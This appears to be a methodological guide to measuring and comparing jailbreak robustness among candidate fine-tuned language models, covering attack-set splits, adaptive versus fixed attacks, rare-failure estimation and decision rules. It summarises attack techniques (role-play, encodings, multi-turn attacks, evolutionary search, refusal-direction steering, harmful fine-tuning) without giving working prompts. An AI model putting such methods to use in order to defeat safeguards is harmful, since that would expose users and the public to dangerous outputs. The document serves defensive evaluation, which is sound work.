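Many attack sets pair every request in one list with every template in another. Any split of the finished prompts then leaves some request or template on both sides. To avoid this overlap, the developer has to split the two lists separately and discard the prompts that combine a request from one side with a template from the other.

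Combining 200 requests with 20 templates gives 4,000 prompts. Suppose validation gets 100 requests and 10 templates, and the final test gets the rest. Each set then has 1,000 prompts, and the developer discards the 2,000 that pair a validation request with a final-test template or the reverse. Splitting the requests and templates equally among training, validation and the final test keeps only a third of the prompts. Losing these prompts matters little, because most of the work is in writing good requests and templates, which a program can then combine with little effort.

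Before dividing the requests, the developer should translate or decode each prompt into plain language, then group the prompts that contain the same request. A search for similar wording won't match a request in Zulu with its English original.

### Fixed lists and adaptive attacks

A fixed list of attacks takes little work to run, anyone can rerun it, and every candidate gets the same prompts, so none does worse because it drew harder ones. An adaptive attack takes more work, and its success depends on how hard the attacker tries, but it is closer to what a determined user would do.

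A fixed list of attacks can greatly understate how easily a model can be broken. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one fine-tuned model, MetaSecAlign, a benchmark's static attacks had a reported success rate of 2%, while adaptive attacks succeeded 96% of the time. The researchers checked the attacks by hand, so errors by an automated judge can't explain the difference. On a selected subset of the tests, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and human attackers collectively succeeded every time. The human attackers were over 500 participants in a competition, so a typical team of testers would presumably find fewer successful attacks.

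These results are not a ranking of the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose whichever attack they thought most likely to work on each. They caution that the numbers are not necessarily comparable. They also deliberately asked only whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break.

The developer with 12 candidates needs to know how hard it is to make each one fail. If every candidate fails on 1% of a fixed list and on 95% of attacks from people with unlimited time, neither test separates them well. The developer should limit the attackers' effort so that some attacks succeed and others fail, or record how many tries each success took, as Redwood did with minutes.

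### How a fixed list favours some candidates

Lists of attacks often consist of those that have already succeeded against a particular model. If that model is one of the candidates, the list makes it look worse than it is, by an amount that depends on how the attacks were selected.

For each attack an attacker might try, let p be the probability that it works on candidate A in one attempt. Let μ be the average of p over all these attacks and σ² its variance. The attacker tries each attack once and keeps those that work. An attack's chance of making the list is proportional to p, so when the developer runs the listed attacks on A again, their average success rate is

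(average of p²) / (average of p) = μ + σ²/μ.

Now suppose that candidate B is equally robust, with the same mean and variance, and let ρ be the correlation between an attack's probability of working on A and its probability of working on B. On B, the listed attacks succeed at an average rate of μ + ρσ²/μ. Although the candidates are equally good, A appears worse by

(1 − ρ) × σ²/μ.

Suppose one attack in five works on A half the time, and the rest never work. Then μ is 10% and σ² is 0.04. The listed attacks succeed on A 50% of the time. If B's weaknesses are unrelated to A's, the same attacks succeed on B 10% of the time. If the weaknesses overlap heavily, with ρ at 0.75, they succeed on B 40% of the time and the error shrinks to 10 points. Fine-tuned versions of one model probably share many weaknesses, but a 10-point error could still hide a real difference.

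Attacks found against an older model cause a different error, because developers often train on them. In ARES, for example, Liang and colleagues search adaptively for a model's failures and then use them to retrain both the model and its reward model.

Suppose candidates C and D each fail on 20% of attacks in general, but D also trained on the failures of last year's model, which lowers its failure rate on attacks of that kind to 5%. Testing on last year's attacks would put D ahead by 15 points. If such attacks make up a tenth of those the released model will face, D's overall failure rate is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%, and its real advantage is 1.5 points.

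### Replayed and fresh attacks on four generations of Gemma

*Cross-Generational Transfer of Adversarial Attacks Reveals Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment in LLMs* (Mitra, 2026) compared replayed attacks with fresh ones on four generations of Google's Gemma models. For each model, an evolutionary search altered and recombined attacks for 200 rounds, keeping the most successful attack for each combination of strategy, encoding and type of harm. Mitra ran the search three times per model and replayed each resulting collection on the other three models.

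Attacks evolved against the model itself succeeded 59.4% of the time on Gemma 1, 68.7% on Gemma 3 and 33.9% on Gemma 4. Attacks replayed from other generations succeeded about 49–52% of the time on Gemma 1, 44–46% on Gemma 3 and 14–18% on Gemma 4. Gemma 4 was the safest of these three on both tests, but Gemma 3 was easier to break than Gemma 1 with attacks evolved against the model itself and harder to break with replayed attacks.

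Leaving out the attacks found against the two models being compared, Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, doesn't resolve the disagreement. The attacks found against Gemma 2 and Gemma 4 succeeded on Gemma 3 in 44.5% and 45.5% of cases, and on Gemma 1 about half the time. Replayed attacks apparently missed weaknesses specific to Gemma 3, which only a search against Gemma 3 would find.

The evidence for this reversal is fairly weak. The replayed attacks separate the two models by only a few points, and each model had only three runs. The judge was also unreliable. A larger model judged 52 of the same responses, and the two judges' agreement about harm had a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The Gemma generations also differ in size and design, so they are likely to share fewer weaknesses than 12 fine-tuned versions of one model.

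Mitra's own baseline is evidence against the study's conclusion that static benchmarks would miss the decline in safety at Gemma 3. Mitra also sent each model 400 HarmBench requests without evolving them, and the same rise and fall appeared. Evolution raised the success rates by 7 to 14 points, and subtracting any amounts in that range still leaves Gemma 3 with a higher rate than Gemma 1. A fixed list written without any of these models in mind therefore ranked the two models in the same order as the fresh attacks did. Where a list comes from may matter more than whether it is fixed.

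### Attacking every candidate equally

A developer who wants a fixed list can pool equal numbers of attacks found against each of the 12 candidates, which cancels most of the bias. But the pool omits how long the attacks took to find. If finding 50 took an hour for candidate A and ten hours for candidate B, that difference is the best evidence that B is safer, so the developer should record the effort as well as the attacks.

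Another option is to compare candidates in pairs, leaving out the attacks found against either one. The 12 candidates come from six training runs, each saved at two stopping points. Two versions from the same run probably share most of their weaknesses, so an attack found against one is nearly an attack found against the other. To compare candidates from different runs, the developer should therefore drop the attacks found against any of the four models from those two runs, which leaves the attacks found against the other eight.

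The best remedy, which also takes the most work, is to attack every candidate afresh with equal effort. *Comparison requires valid measurement* likens unequal effort to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. It gives an example from jailbreak research in which one attack had a reported success rate of 31% with a single response per request, and the other had 89% with 392 responses per request. The paper also reports a test in which the 160 supposedly harmful prompts were sent undisguised to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high level of randomness. For 83% of the prompts, at least one response counted as a success. Sending each candidate the undisguised requests for the same number of tries is a useful baseline because it separates the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition.

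Human testers are harder to equalise than programs. If one tester succeeds on 20% of tries and another on 10%, giving each a different candidate creates a twofold difference in measured failure rates between equally good models. Testers also improve with practice, and may try less hard against a model they believe is the safe one. The developer can address these problems by hiding the candidates' names and rotating the testers, which extends the random daily assignment that Redwood used. With 12 candidates, 12 testers and 12 sessions, each tester can attack every candidate once, with one tester on each candidate per session. Every candidate then faces the same testers, spread evenly across early and late sessions.

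Automated attacks have settings, and the best settings for one candidate may be poor for another. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides a protocol for choosing them separately for each model. It studies tampering, in which someone with a copy of the model's parameters usually retrains it to stop refusing. Most of its attacks therefore aren't prompts, but the difficulty with settings is the same. For each combination of 21 models and nine attacks, search software ran 40 trials with different settings. The researchers kept the trial with the highest harm score among those that lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than 10%. This limit excludes attacks that mostly break the model. Without it, one attack reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on that test from 59% to 18%.

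Equal numbers of trials matter because an attack setting that works may be hard to find. If one setting in 20 works, 40 trials have about an 87% chance of including at least one that does (1 − 0.95^40), compared with 40% for 10 trials. A developer who tunes an attack on one candidate and reuses the settings on the other 11 gives each of those 11 a single trial. Weak testing has probably inflated results across this field. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers on defences often claimed resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful retraining, while outside testers estimated several hundred for the best defences.

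One of their experiments closely resembles the developer's choice among configurations. They took a weakened attack, limited to 64 training steps with 2% harmful data, and found its best settings against an undefended model. They tuned two defences against that fixed attack, then re-tuned the attacks against each defended model. Some of the gains lasted after this re-tuning. With a defence called Booster on Qwen3-8B, tuning the defence reduced the harm score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Against the full-strength attack, every version still scored at least 0.82. A configuration chosen because it resists weak attacks may therefore keep that advantage when the attacker re-tunes, and still fail against a stronger attacker.

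An adaptive attacker that sees the judge's scores may also learn to fool the judge instead of the candidate. Mazeika and colleagues recommend holding out the judge for a similar reason. The developer can use one judge to guide the search and another to count the successes, and have people read a sample of those successes.

### Which attacks the validation set should resemble

Before release, no one knows which attacks the model will face. Logs from an earlier model help, but they over-represent the attacks that worked on that model.

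The developer often doesn't need to know the exact mix. Suppose candidate A fails on 4% of role-play attacks and 20% of translation attacks, while candidate B fails on 10% and 8%. If role-play makes up a share w of attacks, A is safer when

4w + 20(1 − w) < 10w + 8(1 − w),

which is true when w is more than two-thirds. A developer who expects role-play to make up somewhere between 30% and 60% of attacks can choose B without settling on a number. If the plausible range includes two-thirds, the choice depends on a guess, and the developer should say so when reporting it.

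This calculation covers only the families the developer has thought of. To simulate unknown families, the developer can leave out one known family at a time. Fomin did this with datasets, using a procedure from research on domain generalisation, which studies how to train models that work on kinds of data they have never seen. Fomin cites Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) for it. Results can vary greatly with what is left out, so no single held-out family can represent all the others. When Fomin held out a dataset of attacks on models that use tools, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of them and the one for Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

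Applying the full procedure to safety fine-tuning would mean retraining every configuration for each family left out. With six families and six training runs behind the 12 candidates, that is 36 runs, and Fomin warns that the cost could be prohibitive when fine-tuning is expensive. A cheaper version keeps the validation families out of training for all 12 candidates and recalculates the ranking with each validation family removed in turn. If removing translation changes the winner, the choice depends on that family, and the developer should collect more attacks before deciding. Fomin also points out that when the sources were built in similar ways, leaving one out understates how much performance will drop after release.

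### A split for the 12 candidates

The developer should fix the split before training begins, since all 12 configurations have to exclude the same material. One reasonable division is:

| | Training | Validation | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 100 others | 100 others, some on new topics |
| Attack families | Translation, persuasive paraphrase | Role-play, rewriting by a second model | Role-play with new templates, encodings such as Base64 |
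| Format | One message | One message, several messages | One message, several messages, tool use |
| Attackers | Failures of last year's model, generator X | Human team 1, generator Y | Human team 2, generator Z |

Role-play appears in both validation and the final test to help explain any drop in the chosen candidate's performance. If the candidate does worse on new role-play attacks that are about as hard, its validation score was probably lucky. If it does worse only on encodings, its resistance probably doesn't extend to that technique. We couldn't separate these explanations if the final test used only new attack families.

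For validation, each candidate first gets the same 200 fixed prompts, none of which were tested on any candidate during writing. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 20% one takes about that many prompts, provided they are varied enough to count as independent. Each of the 12 members of team 1 then attacks every candidate for an hour, in the rotation described above, which takes 144 person-hours. Finally, the automated rewriting attack gets 40 trials per candidate, or 480 in all, with the same query limit in each trial.

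Team 2 starts after the choice and attacks only the chosen candidate, without seeing which attacks worked for team 1. After the final test, all the successful attacks can go into the training data for next year's model, and next year's tests will then need new attacks.

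## How to estimate a rare failure rate for each candidate

The developer can run the validation attacks on all 12 candidates and count the failures. Counting works when attacks succeed 10% or 20% of the time. But a candidate may give a harmful answer to a particular prompt only once in 10,000 tries, in which case it will almost always look safe after a handful of tries.

The simplest remedy is to send each prompt many times and count the failures. If the candidate's failure probability p on each try is 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in k tries, 1 − (1 − p)^k, is about 1% for 100 tries, 10% for 1,000 and 63% for 10,000. A single failure shows that the prompt can cause a failure, but gives little information about how often it does. The estimated rate is typically off by a fraction 1/√(kp) of the true rate, where kp is the expected number of failures. To get within about 10%,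 the developer needs about 100 failures, which here means about a million answers to one prompt. Importance sampling, subset simulation and extreme-value forecasting are ways to estimate the rate with far fewer answers.

### How many tries to allow

Sampling each request many times can separate models that look almost equally safe on a single try. Angell and colleagues sent their 313 undisguised requests to Phi-4 and Llama-3.1-8B. With one greedy answer per request, the number of requests answered harmfully differed by only two between the models. After 10,000 samples per request, Phi-4 had answered 27.1% of the requests harmfully at least once, and Llama-3.1-8B had done so for 74.0%.

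Drawing more samples can also reverse the order of two models. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B, but it answered more of them harmfully after about 1,000 samples per request. (The paper's text has "Llama-3.2-8B" here, but none of its five models has that name, and only Llama-3.1-8B fits its other figures.) The early order also appeared in a smaller test in the same paper, with 100 samples for each of 100 requests, where Llama-3.1-8B failed on 11% of requests and Qwen2.5-7B on 17%.

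Reversals like this happen when one model's failures are concentrated on a few requests and the other's are spread thinly over many. Suppose candidate A fails half the time on 5% of requests, candidate B fails on average once in 1,000 tries on 40% of requests, and neither fails on any others. With one try per request, A fails on 2.5% of requests and B on 0.04%. With 1,000 tries, A fails at least once on 5% and B on about 25%. Because the ranking depends on the number of tries, the developer should fix that number before seeing any results, based on how often a real attacker could repeat a request before losing the account.

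Repeating one wording of a request can still miss a weakness, so some of the samples are better used on new wordings. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to disguise them. The rewrites often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. Qwen2.5-7B had an estimated probability of zero on a request for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, and 14% on a version that used the word "degrade". Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates would exaggerate the effect, but fresh samples confirmed it. With 100 new tries per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on 61% of requests in their worst wording, compared with 11% in the original.

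### Importance sampling

If harmful answers are too rare to sample, the developer can sample from a deliberately less safe version of the candidate and correct for the difference. The steps are to draw k answers from the unsafe version, have a judge mark each as harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0), and compute

estimated rate = (1/k) × sum over answers of [P(answer | candidate) / P(answer | unsafe version)] × h.

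Each answer's weight is its probability under the candidate divided by its probability under the unsafe version. A failure that the unsafe version gives 1,000 times as often as the candidate therefore counts as a thousandth of a failure, and the weighted average over the unsafe version's answers is an unbiased estimate of the candidate's failure rate.

Suppose the candidate gives one harmful answer with probability 0.0001, and the unsafe version gives it with probability 0.2. The weight is the ratio of the two, 0.0005. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 100 will be the harmful one, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.0001. Its typical error is about 9%. Counting the candidate's own harmful answers would take more than a million samples to be as precise. Real cases are more complicated because there are many possible harmful answers with different weights.

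Angell and colleagues made their unsafe versions without retraining. They recorded a model's internal activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Partly removing that direction while the model writes makes it refuse less. Removing too much makes the unsafe version write answers that the candidate would hardly ever give, which makes the estimate erratic. The researchers therefore blended the unsafe version with the original, and let the unsafe version write only the opening of each answer before the original took over. After the switch, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, so the weight depends only on the opening. They used a tenth of the requests to choose how strongly to steer, how much to blend and when to switch.

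With 1,000 samples per request, the results generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary samples, and the paper reports reaching rates near 1 in 10,000 with 500. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, tested on 20 questions each, and it reduced the sampling needed most where the behaviour was rarest. The smallest estimates remain unchecked. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, the 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average, and the comparison excluded requests whose ordinary samples contained no failures. One of the paper's estimates for Phi-4 is 5 in a trillion, which is too small to confirm with any feasible number of samples.

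The worst errors come from harmful answers that the unsafe version almost never gives. If the example included a second harmful answer, with probability 0.0003 under the candidate but one in a million under the unsafe version, the true rate would be 0.0004. The second answer would have a 0.05% chance of appearing in 500 samples, so the estimate would nearly always be about 0.0001, a quarter of the true rate. If the answer did appear, its weight would be 300 and the estimate would jump to 60%. The estimator is unbiased because these rare jumps balance the usual shortfall, but a developer who runs it once will almost certainly get an estimate that is too low.

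To use importance sampling, a developer needs the model's parameters, or some other way to build an unsafe version of the model, and the probability of each sampled answer under both the original and the unsafe version. A developer has these for its own candidates. Angell and colleagues tested the method only on single messages to models that don't reason at length before answering. Longer outputs are likely to be harder, because each answer's weight is a product over every word the unsafe version wrote.

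Comparisons between candidates can also be unfair. Half of the 12 candidates learned to back out of a harmful answer after a few words of apparent agreement. If an unsafe version writes only the opening, these candidates may still produce few harmful answers, so an estimate from 500 samples would be noisier and usually too low. The developer should choose the steering settings separately for each candidate, and report how many harmful answers each estimate rests on and how much of the estimate comes from the largest weight. The developer can check the estimates by drawing 10,000 ordinary answers to a few prompts with estimated rates near 1 in 1,000 and counting the failures. There should be about ten if the estimates are right.

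### Subset simulation

Subset simulation reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. Engineers developed it to estimate small failure probabilities, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, apply it to language models in a method named RareTrap. Their failures are runaway responses, which go on for 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) or more, and responses that repeat themselves endlessly. For length, the procedure is:

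1. Send 1,000 random prompts and measure the responses.
2. Set a threshold that the longest 100 responses reach. A random prompt reaches it with probability of about p0 = 0.1.
3. Make small random changes to those 100 prompts, keeping a changed prompt only if its response still reaches the threshold. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts above the threshold, including the original 100. A further rule for accepting changes keeps the prompts distributed as the random source would produce them.
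4. Set a higher threshold in the same way and repeat, until at least a tenth of the current responses reach 20,000 tokens.

Each completed level multiplies the probability by p0, so

estimated rate = p0^(completed levels) × (final share that fails).

With three completed levels and 300 failures among the last 1,000 responses, the estimate is 0.1³ × 0.3 = 0.0003. This takes 1,000 + 3 × 900 = 3,700 responses. The same number of random prompts would produce about one failure.

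A run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort went similarly. The thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118, and the estimated rate of responses reaching 20,000 tokens was 0.0335%. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with ordinary random sampling in four cases. They ran the method five times in each case, and its average estimates fell within the 95% intervals from random sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in those comparisons.

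The method needs only prompts and responses, so an outside tester can use it too. But it also needs a graded measure of severity, and a judge that only labels answers "harmful" or "harmless" gives the procedure no intermediate levels. A five-point scale isn't much better. If 99% of answers score zero, no threshold separates the worst tenth, and Eshra and colleagues warn that ties can bias the estimate. A candidate that either refuses or gives complete instructions, with nothing in between, would be hard to assess even with a finer score, because its mildly bad answers may not lead to its worst ones.

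The estimated rate also applies only to an artificial source of prompts. RareTrap uses the vocabulary of a second, smaller model to turn random numbers into 40-token strings, which are mostly nonsense in mixed scripts. On the repetition test, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning failed 1.2 times as often as Qwen3.8-27B with one small model supplying the vocabulary, and 7 times as often with another. Prompt length also changes the gap between models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B produced runaway responses about 13 times as often as Qwen3-14B on 20-token prompts, and about 300 times as often on 80-token prompts. A fair comparison of the 12 candidates requires the same prompt source and settings for all of them, with several runs each. Even then, it identifies the safest candidate only for prompts of that kind.

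Realistic prompts would give a more meaningful rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes simulating the conversations a model will have after release and measuring how often it misbehaves in them. The resulting estimates were informative about rates after release, and more accurate than estimates from adversarially selected conversations. Public collections of chats could also be used as the starting point, so outsiders can run such tests. But Eshra and colleagues point out that direct sampling of this kind loses resolution when failures become rare enough. It is therefore better suited to measuring sycophancy than to measuring how often a model gives instructions for a weapon.

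### Forecasting from a small test

A test of 1,000 queries can't contain the worst of the next 100,000, but it may show how quickly the worst query gets worse as their number grows. Jones and colleagues first estimate each query's elicitation probability p, then convert it to a score

ψ = −log(−log p),

which rises as p rises. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that under fairly general conditions the highest scores lie near a straight line:

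ψ(n) = c + d × log n,

where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger n.

Suppose one query in 100 has a failure probability above 0.0001, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above 0.001. The scores, −log(−log p), are −2.22 and −1.93, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries, n, adds 0.29. At n = 100,000 the score is about −1.36, which converts back to a probability of exp(−exp(1.36)), or 2%. So if the worst query in a test of 1,000 fails about once in 1,000 tries, the worst of 100,000 queries is predicted to fail about once in 50.

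To test such forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst of up to 90,000. The forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was about 50-fold (1.7 powers of ten) because some misses were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time, because typical queries are a poor guide to the worst ones.

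Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but excludes every answer that gives the same help in different words. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query and checked each for a telltale keyword. The average error in that test was only about 1.5-fold.

In the experiment most relevant to choosing among candidates, Jones and colleagues used forecasts to predict which of two attacking models, one cheap and one expensive, would find a worse query on a fixed budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always giving the more common answer. When the true difference was more than a factor of 100, they were right 79% of the time. Two fine-tuned versions of one model will rarely differ by that much, so forecasts are more useful for deciding whether any candidate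 is safe enough to release than for ranking close ones.

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to replace the single harmful sentence with an estimate of the probability of any harmful answer. They then ask how likely it is that at least one of n new queries has a failure probability above some level τ:

1 − F(τ)^n,

where F(τ) is the share of test queries at or below τ. If one test query in 1,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 1,000 new queries will do so is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. This formula extends no line beyond the data. If no test query exceeds τ, the forecast is zero however many queries follow.

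The formula predicted well when the researchers used 30% of 7,725 rewritten requests to forecast the rest. But each original request had 25 rewrites, and the researchers split the rewrites at random, so nearly every request in the other 70% also appeared in the 30% with different wording. Splitting by original request would have been a harder and more realistic test.

Forecasting needs either token probabilities or many sampled answers per query, and every candidate should get the same queries. The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adapt to the model, and a new family of attacks could immediately make the fitted line inaccurate. The slope also depends on only ten queries, possibly a different ten for each candidate, so two equally safe candidates may get very different forecasts.

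### Using weaker versions to find failures

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), an early study of this kind for trained agents, dealt with a similar choice. Its agents controlled a simulated car, which failed by hitting a wall, or a simulated human body, which failed by falling over. The finished agents failed too rarely for random tests to show where they were weak. Earlier versions of the same agents had failed often, so the researchers trained a predictor on those failures and used it to pick difficult starting situations for testing the finished agents.

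Choosing difficult situations makes failures look too common, and importance sampling corrects for it. If f(x) is the predicted failure probability in situation x, the researchers drew random situations, accepted each for testing with probability √f(x), and computed

estimated rate = (average of √f over random situations) × (average of failure/√f over tested situations),

where failure is 1 or 0. Here the reweighting applies to the inputs, whereas Angell and colleagues reweight the outputs. A developer could do both.

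For the typical walking agent, random testing needed an average of 110,000 attempts (about 77 hours) to find one failure, while guided testing needed 33. Estimating the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence took 510,000 attempts with random testing and 15,000 with guided testing.

Uesato and colleagues then tried to pick the most reliable of 50 walking agents saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of the agents never failed, so choosing among those 36 was a guess. Zero failures only puts an upper limit on an agent's failure rate, and the limit was about the same for all of them. Guided testing quickly exposed the weak agents and selected one that was more than three times as robust as the average choice from random testing. The developer with 12 candidates faces much the same problem, although walking agents have a well-defined starting position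 that a program can draw at random, and no judge is needed to detect a fall.

The approach depends on weak and strong versions failing in related ways. Uesato and colleagues also tried replaying the situations that had caused failures in training. This found no failures in one walking agent, which had learned to handle all of those situations but still failed in others. For the 12 candidates, the developer can train a predictor on early checkpoints, but should take an equal number from each of the six training runs, because a predictor trained on one run would mostly find that run's weaknesses.

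The effort needed to find a failure is also a useful measure, especially for human attackers, whose tries are hard to define. If each try succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p tries on average. But one success gives a very noisy estimate. If B is twice as easy to break as A, the first success against B still comes later than the first against A about a third of the time. Telling such a pair apart with 80% reliability takes about 33 successes per candidate. At Redwood's rates of one success every 13 and 26 minutes, the 12 hours that team 1 works on each candidate would yield about 55 and 28 successes, which is just enough.

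The developer should divide the total testing time by the number of successful attacks. This counts the hours in which a tester found nothing, which an average over successful attempts would leave out. Time per success also measures something different from a failure rate over a fixed set of prompts, because a good attacker finds the weakest spot and keeps returning to it. A candidate with one severe weakness can do well on the fixed prompts and still fail within minutes when a tester attacks it.

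### When the judge is wrong more often than the model

If failures are rare enough, most of the outputs a judge flags will be harmless. Suppose a candidate produces 100,000 outputs, of which 10 are true failures. A judge that catches all 10 but also flags 0.1% of harmless outputs will flag about 110 in total, so only about 9% of its flags are real failures. A failure rate calculated from the raw count of flags would be about 11 times the true rate.

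The judge's mistakes also make it harder to rank candidates. A second candidate with 20 true failures would have about 120 flags, only 10 more than the first, and that difference is smaller than the chance variation of about 15. The judge's error rate may also depend on the candidate's style. If the first candidate discusses dangerous topics at length before refusing, and the judge wrongly flags 0.15% of its harmless outputs instead of 0.1%, the first candidate gets 50 extra flags and looks worse than the second, which fails twice as often.

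When the judge's error rates are known, the developer can correct for them on average:

true rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.0011 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.001), or about 0.0001. But because the correction subtracts two nearly equal numbers, the estimate doubles if the false-alarm rate is really 0.0009 instead of 0.001.

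Second-stage review works better. People read all 110 flagged outputs, without knowing which candidate produced them, and keep the 10 real failures. Reading 110 outputs takes an afternoon, whereas reading all 100,000 would be impractical. A stronger and slower model can do a first pass if people check a sample of the outputs it rejects. Review removes the false alarms but not the chance variation in the number of real failures. If one candidate has 10 confirmed failures and another has 20, the difference is still only 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

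Failures that the judge missed are harder to find because they are scattered among 99,890 unflagged outputs. If the judge gives graded scores, the developer can also read some of the doubtful cases. Suppose 2,000 outputs have middling scores, and people read 200 of them at random and find one failure, which represents ten among the 2,000. The estimate rises from 10 failures to 20 because of a single output, so it is very uncertain, but it shows that the first figure may have been too low. The developer can also add known failures from older models to the outputs the judge scores and measure what share it flags. That share will probably overstate how well the judge catches failures, because the known failures are ones that someone had already noticed.

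Importance sampling is especially sensitive to judge errors. In the earlier example, each truly harmful answer had a weight of 0.0005. The unsafe version gives harmless answers less often than the candidate does, so those answers have an average weight of about 1.25. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless answer among 500 samples, it adds about 1.25/500 = 0.0025 to the estimate, which is about 25 times the true rate. Reviewers should therefore check the flagged answers with the largest weights first.

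### One estimate for each candidate

For each of the 12 candidates, the developer draws 500 samples from an unsafe version on each of the 100 validation requests, for a total of 600,000 answers. Counting failures in 10,000 ordinary samples per request would take 12 million answers. The developer then averages the 100 estimated probabilities for each candidate, giving more weight to the kinds of request that attackers are more likely to make.

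The uncertainty in that average comes mostly from the choice of requests. Suppose a candidate fails 10% of the time on one request in every 100 and almost never on the others, so its true average is about 0.1%. A set of 100 requests has a 37% chance of containing none of the failure-prone requests, which gives an estimate near zero, and a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives an estimate of about 0.2% or higher. Taking 5,000 samples per request instead of 500 would not change those chances. Once each request's estimate is reasonably stable, the developer should spend the remaining budget on more requests.

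Giving every candidate the same requests removes part of this luck from the comparison. For each request, the developer subtracts candidate B's estimated probability from candidate A's, then averages the 100 differences. The standard error of that average is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √100. If one request accounts for most of the gap between A and B, the standard error will be nearly as large as the gap, and the developer should test more requests of that kind before treating either as safer.

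## How to choose among the candidates

Once the developer has failure rates for the candidates, the choice still depends on how to combine them. Suppose four of the 12 candidates face the same 600 attacks, 200 from each of three families, and then a set of harmless requests:

| Candidate | Role-play failures | Rewriting failures | Several-message failures | All 600 attacks | Harmless requests refused |
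|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 22 | 27 (4.5%) | 12% |
| B | 12 | 11 | 13 | 36 (6.0%) | 10% |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 (0.7%) | 60% |
| D | 9 | 8 | 12 | 29 (4.8%) | 14% |

### Limits come before rankings

C has by far the fewest failures, but it refuses most harmless requests. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on every attack test, and a model too damaged to write working instructions does nearly as well. The developer should therefore reject any candidate that over-refuses or fails the capability gate, and rank only the rest. A 20% limit on over-refusal removes C. Redwood similarly fixed story quality before comparing its classifiers, and Anthropic used a capability gate, with a geometric-mean score, in a trial of 1,601 training methods.

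The developer could instead combine over-refusal and the attack results into a single score, but then a low enough attack success rate can offset almost any amount of over-refusal. If each point of over-refusal counts as 0.05 points of attack success, C scores 3.7 and D scores 5.5, so the developer would still choose C.

A limit works only if the developer measures over-refusal precisely enough. *ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that searches for safety training recipes. It accepts a new model only if compliance with harmless requests has fallen by no more than three percentage points, which it checks on 50 requests. Each request is worth two points, so the system allows a loss of one request but not two. With 200 requests, D's 14% over-refusal rate would have a 95% confidence interval from about 9% to 19%, just inside the 20% limit. The developer should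 also set the limit before seeing any results, or it will be tempting to change it to admit a favourite.

### Five decision rules and what they assume

A has the **lowest mean attack success rate**, at 4.5%, with two fewer failures than D. It is the right choice if attackers use the three families about equally often. Let w be the share of attacks that use several messages, and suppose the other two families split the rest evenly. A's failure rate is then 1.25(1 − w) + 11w and D's is 4.25(1 − w) + 6w, in percent. A is therefore safer only when w is below 37.5%, which is just above the 33% given by equal weighting.

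A developer can choose the candidate with the **lowest failure rate on its worst family** of attacks. That would be D at 6.0%, ahead of B at 6.5% and A at 11.0%. This assumes that attackers will find a candidate's weakest family and keep using it, which is likely if they share jailbreaks that work. But the rule uses only a third of the data, and it gets noisier as the developer divides the attacks into smaller families. A candidate with a true failure rate of 5% in each of 20 families will typically have a measured rate of about 13% in its worst family if each family has only 30 attacks.

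**Lowest severity-weighted loss.** Some failures are much worse than others, so the developer can weight each failure by severity and choose the configuration with the lowest total. Suppose a partial answer counts as 1 and complete instructions count as 10. If A gave complete instructions 6 times, D 5 times and B once, the totals are 81, 74 and 45. B has the lowest total despite failing most often, and would with any weight above 2.8 for complete instructions. The choice therefore depends little on the exact weight, but it does depend on very few cases of complete instructions. If B and D were equally likely to have produced each of the six cases they had between them, a split at least as uneven as five to one would happen 22% of the time.

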